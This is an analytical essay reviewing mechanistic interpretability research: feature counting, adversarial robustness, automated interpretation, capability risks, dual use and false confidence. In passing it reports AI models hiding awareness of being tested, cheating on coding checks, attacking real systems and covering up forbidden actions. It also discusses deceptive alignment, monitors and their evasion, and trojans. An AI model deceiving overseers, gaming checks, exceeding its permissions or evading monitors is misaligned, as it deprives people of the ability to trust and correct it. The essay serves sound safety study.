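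The result could still depend on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. Bereska and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, which comes out longer with a finer ruler. On a small artificial task, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew, as long as the penalty for using many features was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept rising because the autoencoder split single features into smaller and smaller pieces, while a very strong penalty made features disappear.

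Bereska and colleagues also tried the measure on networks in training. In a network learning modular addition, the feature count fell sharply at grokking. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the count by up to half. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons *more* polysemantic, since each feature has to spread over several neurons to survive. They suggest that these redundant copies leave room for fewer features. If so, neurons with several meanings are not by themselves a sign of superposition.

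The most surprising result concerns adversarial training, in which developers make a network more robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it. The 2024 review had stressed a "duality" between interpretability and robustness, meaning that robust models tend to be easier to interpret and vice versa. Elhage and colleagues had suggested a possible reason. If attackers exploit the interference between overlapping features, adversarial training should reduce the overlap, which should also make the network easier to interpret.

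Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers of various sizes. Adversarial training added features when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, and removed them when the task was hard or the network small. Networks separating two classes ended up with as many as twice the effective features they had before, while networks separating ten classes lost up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, but those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper network, the early layers lost up to half their features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in the late layers vanished when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

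So robust models can't be more readable simply because they hold fewer features. Bereska and colleagues suggest two other possibilities. Adversarial training may replace shortcuts that people can't interpret with richer features that they can, or it may improve interpretability only where it also removes features. They didn't measure interpretability, so they can't say which is right, and they haven't established whether superposition causes vulnerability. They also haven't explained why, in some cases, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training then removed them. The duality may well be real, but developers can't assume that making a model robust will also make it simpler to analyse.

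Enumerative safety, a safety case based on listing *all* the features, needs a definite total, which the paper's measure doesn't provide. Bereska and colleagues say that their counts depend on the autoencoder and its settings, and are best for comparing networks measured in the same way. They also say that how finely to divide features is fundamentally ambiguous, since a larger dictionary may split a broad feature into narrow ones, and nobody can be sure whether it has discovered the narrow features or created them.

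It also gives little weight to rarely active features, which may be the ones that matter most. If the example above gains a fifth feature with 0.01% of the total activation, as a trojan with a rare trigger might have, *F* rises only from about 3.364 to 3.367. That is appropriate for a measure of how much a layer compresses its information, but an almost unchanged count is no evidence that nothing dangerous has appeared.

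### Remedies, and a change of aims

Bereska and Gavves propose automation as the main way to reduce the effort that analysis takes and its reliance on people. Some methods search for circuits by disabling activations one at a time and keeping those whose removal hurts performance most. Others use language models as interpreters. Bills and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4 describe what a neuron does based on the texts that activate it. Michaud and colleagues automatically translated what small networks had learned into readable Python code. Automation could speed up AI development as well as safety research, and Bereska and Gavves warn that the tools could become too complicated for people to interpret.

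Automated interpretation has advanced considerably since then. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so a fluent description may still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, as the review's second remedy, combining methods, suggests.

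The third remedy is benchmarks with known answers. Tracr, for example, compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check whether their tools recover the program. But networks with known answers tend to be small and artificial, which brings back the streetlight problem. Tracr had compiled some of the algorithmic networks in which Bereska and colleagues found little or no superposition, so a tool could do well on these networks and still fail on superposition in a language model.

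*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a long paper on the work that remained in the field, by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and elsewhere. Smith and colleagues refer readers to it for a list of faults in sparse autoencoders. One fault they mention themselves is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one, leaving the broader feature inactive when it should be active. An auditor who watched only the broader feature would miss some of the cases it appears to cover.

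Two of its co-authors, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, later explained why their teams had changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Nanda wrote with seven colleagues, describes the DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now picks problems it considers important for AI to go well, tries to solve them directly, and measures its progress with experiments.

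Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives priority to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey's other reasons have more to do with growing demand for partial accounts. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to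 know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

Anthropic already builds monitors for deployed models on tools that translate the models' internal activity into text. Such a monitor can be useful without a full list of features if it catches some problems that other checks would miss. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

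## How interpretability could do harm, and its place among other safety work

Bereska and Gavves think interpretability could also make AI more dangerous. It could speed up the development of systems that nobody knows how to align, help attackers and censors as well as defenders, and lead people to trust models they shouldn't. The review takes most of these arguments from other people and covers them in three short paragraphs. Two of the risks depend on different assumptions, since interpretability can speed up AI development only if it works, while false confidence is mainly a danger if it works less well than people think.

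### Faster capabilities

Bereska and Gavves say that interpretability has historically had little effect on what AI systems can do. They name some recent exceptions: discoveries about scaling laws, new architectures inspired by induction heads (the components behind the induction circuit), and efficiency gains inspired by the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's intermediate activations into predictions of the next word.

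The scaling-law example doesn't hold up. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how developers should divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, recorded how well each one predicted text, and fitted a formula to the results:

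*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the prediction error, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). *E* is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, and the other two terms shrink as the model or its training text grows. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so on a fixed computing budget a developer can increase *N* only by reducing *D*. It was best to increase both in about equal proportion as the budget grew. Chinchilla followed this rule and outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and the same computing budget.

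Hoffmann and colleagues did this using only sizes, token counts and errors, without having to look inside a network. Elsewhere in the review, Bereska and Gavves mention research that connects scaling laws to mechanisms, but that research explains the laws rather than discovering them.

The induction-head example is much stronger. Olsson and colleagues had argued that induction accounts for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this idea to improve state space models, an alternative to transformers that needs less computation on long texts. They tested small models on two artificial tasks. In one, a special marker appears twice in a string of letters, and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. In the other, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must then give the number that goes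 with "a".

A transformer's attention mechanism solved both tasks perfectly, while two state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8% on the marker task. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models couldn't remember what came after a particular event or compare items across a sequence. They designed a new layer called H3 to do both. On ordinary text, the best existing state space model had trailed a transformer by 3.4 points of perplexity (a measure of prediction error), and H3 reduced the gap to 0.4. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 point. But a hybrid with an older state space layer did nearly as well, so most of that gain probably came from adding attention.

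In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues took the same approach with harder versions of the tasks, which they describe as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. Their design matched a 335-million-parameter transformer with 20% less training computation. *Zoology* (2023) calls this approach "mechanistic design". The Hyena models were small, and much of their speed on long texts came from fast convolution algorithms, which did not come from interpretability. Researchers had also tested networks on associative recall, the task with the pairs, since at least 2014, but interpretability added a reason to think that such tasks matter for language.

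The efficiency example is only partly right. A language model normally runs every layer for every word. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) let it stop early on easy words. In the most successful version, the model converts its activation after each layer into probabilities for the next word. If the most likely word is ahead of the second by a large enough margin, the model outputs it and skips the remaining layers. This made models up to three times faster. With a perfect rule for when to stop, an eight-layer model could have summarised news articles using about 1.5 layers per word with almost no loss of quality.

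This resembles the logit lens, but Schuster and colleagues cite neither the logit lens nor the induction-head research, though the review credits both with inspiring their work. Their design most closely follows earlier work on stopping early. Interpretability did contribute, but in a different way from the one the review describes, since they say they were motivated by Geva and colleagues' finding that a model's top prediction can settle at some layer and stay the same through the remaining layers.

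The list of exceptions in the review's discussion of harms overstates interpretability's role in scaling laws and omits two gains mentioned in the methods section. Researchers have used causal abstraction, a framework for testing explanations by intervening on a network, to improve fine-tuning and to compress models. Judging by these papers, interpretability can help people build better models, but its contributions were modest compared with the scaling law, which came from ordinary measurement.

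In November 2026, Barez and colleagues sorted the risks of interpretability into four classes: false confidence, failures in deployment, malicious use and neglect of other research. They didn't include the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, which suggests that this worry has become less prominent, though interpretability may still have sped them up.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that some high-stakes financial and safety-critical businesses avoid AI because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and that better interpretability could help. This effect could matter more commercially. It would be good for safety in those settings, but a larger market for AI would presumably also attract more money for building stronger models.

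### Automation and selective publication

Bereska and Gavves relay the worry that automated interpretability could enable AI systems to improve themselves rapidly. They give little detail, but mention "AI iteration outpacing training". Improving a model now usually requires more training. A system that understood its own weights well enough might be able to edit them directly and improve much faster than people could check the changes.

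In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argues that interpretability could be dangerous in a similar way if it succeeded. If researchers could rewrite GPT-4 as clear, modular code, anyone with that code could optimise it in many ways, and automating the rewriting might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each version of a system builds a better one. If this is right, the comprehensive understanding needed for provable guarantees would also be the most useful kind for speeding up AI.

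Current tools are far from this. They have often failed to help AI agents predict a model's behaviour, which is much easier than redesigning the model. Oversight is the more immediate problem with automation. Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability low on robustness to deception, and they want people to set the criteria for a good explanation and to take over when the system finds something relevant to safety.

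Because interpretability research could speed up AI capabilities, some researchers recommend selective publication, which means withholding results likely to help build stronger models, and favouring lower-risk topics. Bereska and Gavves report this advice without saying which results to withhold. They partly endorse it in their own recommendations, where they call it essential that the field keep its norm of not advancing capabilities.

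The induction-head case shows how difficult it would be to withhold only the dangerous part of such research. Olsson and colleagues' finding was useful for safety because it linked a new ability to a visible change inside the model, but Fu and colleagues used the same research to design an architecture. To prevent that use, someone would have had to foresee it and separate what enabled it from the rest of the research.

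Barez and colleagues argue against restricting interpretability research, because openness lets outsiders repeat experiments, examine claims and find failures. Such checks are especially important in a field that Bereska and Gavves criticise for showing off its best results. Barez and colleagues accept limits on particular details. A researcher who finds how a deployed model's safeguards fail should work with its developer to fix the problem before publishing, and sometimes shouldn't publish at all. This seems more workable than restricting the research, because it concerns a specific weakness in one system and doesn't require anyone to guess what designers of future models will find useful.

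### Dual use

Many interpretability techniques have both beneficial and harmful uses. Bereska and Gavves give the example of model editing, which a developer could use to remove private data or dangerous knowledge, and a government could use to remove facts it dislikes. Whether an edit is unlearning or censorship depends on what people remove and who has the authority to decide.

Barez and colleagues add that editing can insert falsehoods, and that precision makes this worse. A precise edit changes one fact and leaves everything else intact, so it is harder to detect than a clumsy edit that damages the model's other abilities.

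Bereska and Gavves see a similar problem with robustness, because interpretability may help developers find exploitable weaknesses but can also help attackers find them. Barez and colleagues point out that published research on how a model refuses dangerous requests could help someone avoid triggering the refusal, and that a monitor is easier to evade when its signals are public. They advise developers to combine several kinds of safeguard and test them against attackers who know exactly how they work.

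How much interpretability helps an attacker depends partly on their access to the model. Someone who has the weights can already retrain the model, and Barez and colleagues note that even retraining without harmful intent sometimes undoes safety training. For such an attacker, interpretability mostly adds precision.

### False confidence

Overrating a tool can be dangerous even if nobody misuses it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and then runs a tool that finds nothing. If the tool catches 60% of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to

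(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%

If the auditor wrongly believes that the tool catches 95% of deceptive models, the same calculation gives a risk of about 0.55%. The result is still useful evidence, but the auditor underestimates the risk by a factor of nearly eight.

Barez and colleagues describe how interpretability could create false confidence in a model's safety. A safety team might examine the thousand features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, find that none of them causes deception, and declare the model safer. But features the team skipped because their descriptions sounded harmless might still contribute to deception. Tools can also fail silently after deployment. For example, a steering vector can stop working on unfamiliar inputs without producing an error message.

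Even careful reverse engineering can be incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn certain operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. Stander and colleagues later argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team then found gaps in both. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined. "No deception circuit was found among the top 10% of components" is a much weaker but more honest claim than "no deception circuit exists."

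The review cites Charbel-Raphaël and Casper for the warnings about misplaced trust and wasted resources. Charbel-Raphaël's main claim is that researchers could probably do almost everything they want to use interpretability for better without it. For example, if Google DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, it would most likely have found it through ordinary prompting. Interpretability also tends to explain things after the fact, as when researchers saw grokking and then worked out how it happens.

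Charbel-Raphaël also raises Hubinger's point that a deceptively aligned model may have no deceptive plan to find. Just as a factory robot doesn't plan for what it would do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may not have thought about doing so, but might still do it if given the chance.

Richard Ngo replied under Charbel-Raphaël's post that this is the wrong way to reason about new science, because major breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. Another commenter objected that Charbel-Raphaël had listed alternative research programmes without showing that they were valuable. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* grants that the post gives three valid general reasons for doubt, but argues that a blanket critique has to show that interpretability makes no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible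 futures.

Ngo's reply is a good reason to keep some people working on interpretability, but the same argument would justify almost any new field, and Ngo doesn't say how many people that should be. Later experiments partly support Charbel-Raphaël. In the auditing experiments described earlier, the best text-based tools beat those that read a model's internals. The complaint about timing has held up less well. OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active before the main test detected any misalignment, although the researchers who found it already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for.

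Casper's criticism, as Bereska and Gavves present it, is mostly about research standards. Researchers who rely on intuition can mistake a hypothesis for a conclusion, and the field's private vocabulary separates it from related work that could help it. The review also credits Casper with the idea that interpretability could speed up safety research, so Casper is asking for better research rather than an end to it. Interpretability methods often do poorly on benchmarks with planted faults, which should make overconfidence harder to sustain.

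Misplaced confidence can also divert money from safety training or behavioural safeguards that might reduce risk sooner. Barez and colleagues note that one method of tracing features across layers can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* accepts that caution about over-investing may be reasonable, but argues that even people who prefer to wait should hope someone else is doing the research.

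### Which risks interpretability suits

How much effort to put into interpretability depends on which risks one expects. Bereska and Gavves describe a spectrum of risks, from acute problems inside a single model, such as deception or a sudden jump in capability, to gradual, systemic ones, such as economic structures that stop serving people or evolution-like competition that favours AI systems with harmful traits. They think interpretability may help with the acute problems and is less likely to help with the systemic ones.

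For example, if many companies hand their decisions to AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask, competition might still push people out of the economy. An auditor could inspect every model and find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from how the systems and companies interact.

Bereska and Gavves therefore call for a balanced portfolio that also includes governance, the study of complex systems, simulations of many interacting agents, and model evaluations. They say that how useful interpretability seems depends largely on which risks a researcher considers likely. They are right, and this explains why informed people disagree so much about the field. But they don't say which risks they consider most likely, and they don't weight or rank the parts of the portfolio, so a funder who agreed with all of it still wouldn't know whether to spend 5% or 50% on interpretability.

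### Prediction and reinforcement learning

In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) say more about which ways of training are dangerous. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is better understood as a simulator than as an agent. It can imitate a person with goals without sharing those goals. For example, a model telling a story may give the hero enemies because stories usually have them, even though enemies are bad for the hero.

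Dangerous agents could still arise if a simulated character became capable enough to do harm, or if developers turned the simulator into an agent through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving some result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward depends on people's judgements of the model's answers. Bereska and Gavves say RLHF shouldn't count as a reliable alignment method because it "directly optimizes to deceive human evaluators".

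That wording is too strong, because RLHF optimises for approval and rewards deception only when people prefer a false answer to a true one. But this does happen, and becomes more likely as tasks get harder for people to judge, so the conclusion that RLHF is unreliable still follows.

The 2024 review is less critical of prediction. It relays the view that working with pre-trained models is a comparatively safe route to general AI, while reinforcement learning tends to create agents by default. It also describes the leading systems of the time as prediction-trained models that people consider relatively safe. This is hard to reconcile with *Taming Simulators*, which does not count GPT-4 as a pure predictor because it had additional training such as RLHF.

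The reassurance applies to even fewer leading systems now, because developers use much more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023. They train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and agents on long tasks. The objection about fooling human judges doesn't directly apply to automatic checks, but models can learn to exploit gaps in these checks, as the OpenAI model that cheated on coding tasks did.

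One of the review's suggestions for future work has become much more pressing. Bereska and Gavves wanted researchers to study how models trained by reinforcement learning represent rewards and goals, how alignment training changes their circuits, and whether they develop goals of their own during training. They thought this might be critical for the next generation of AI. That generation is now here, and mechanistic interpretability, which has been tested mainly on predictors, may not work as well on it.

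### One layer among several

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues for a portfolio on different grounds. Bereska and Gavves want other research partly because interpretability doesn't suit every risk, whereas Nanda doubts that it can be highly reliable even at detecting deception, the task that seems to suit it best. The methods make errors, researchers have no correct answer to compare the results with, and it is very hard to prove that deception is absent. Nanda is no more confident in tests of outward behaviour, since a sufficiently intelligent system could get round them. Nanda concludes that current approaches of any kind won't provide highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems.

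Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth funding, as one layer of "defence in depth". Other layers include scenarios that tempt a model to reveal its intentions, and fine-tuning it to be more forthcoming. Nanda thinks people came to see interpretability as the only right approach partly because they held flawed behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either.

Layers of safety checks are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss 40% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, together they miss only 16%, but if they miss the same models, they still miss 40%. The best argument for interpretability in its current state is probably that it may fail for different reasons than behavioural checks do. A model that recognises a test and behaves well may pass every behavioural check, but a monitor that reads its activations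 has some chance of detecting the deception. Nobody has established how independent the failures of these two kinds of check are.

A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that a developer may need to do more than find a deceptive model. The developer may also have to convince other people that it is deceptive, or use it safely despite knowing that it is. Interpretability doesn't obviously help with either, so the commenter considers it a worse target for research effort.

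Barez and colleagues reach much the same position as Nanda, describing interpretability as one component of a layered strategy. They add that it can help check and control a model but can't determine what the model should value. They also leave open whether safety will always require interpretability, because better training might one day remove the failures that now lead researchers to look inside models. In the near term, they expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable.

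Barez and colleagues recommend spreading investment across interpretability, behavioural evaluation, training, monitoring, the software that surrounds a model, and technical governance. Most of this work concerns individual AI systems, so they leave less room than Bereska and Gavves for research on economies and interacting agents. Neither group specifies how much investment each area should receive. Barez and colleagues do propose that before investing heavily in interpretability, a funder should estimate how much safety it would add compared with spending the same resources elsewhere. This would require comparing, for example, a better deception monitor with a better law, and neither survey contains a common measure for doing so.
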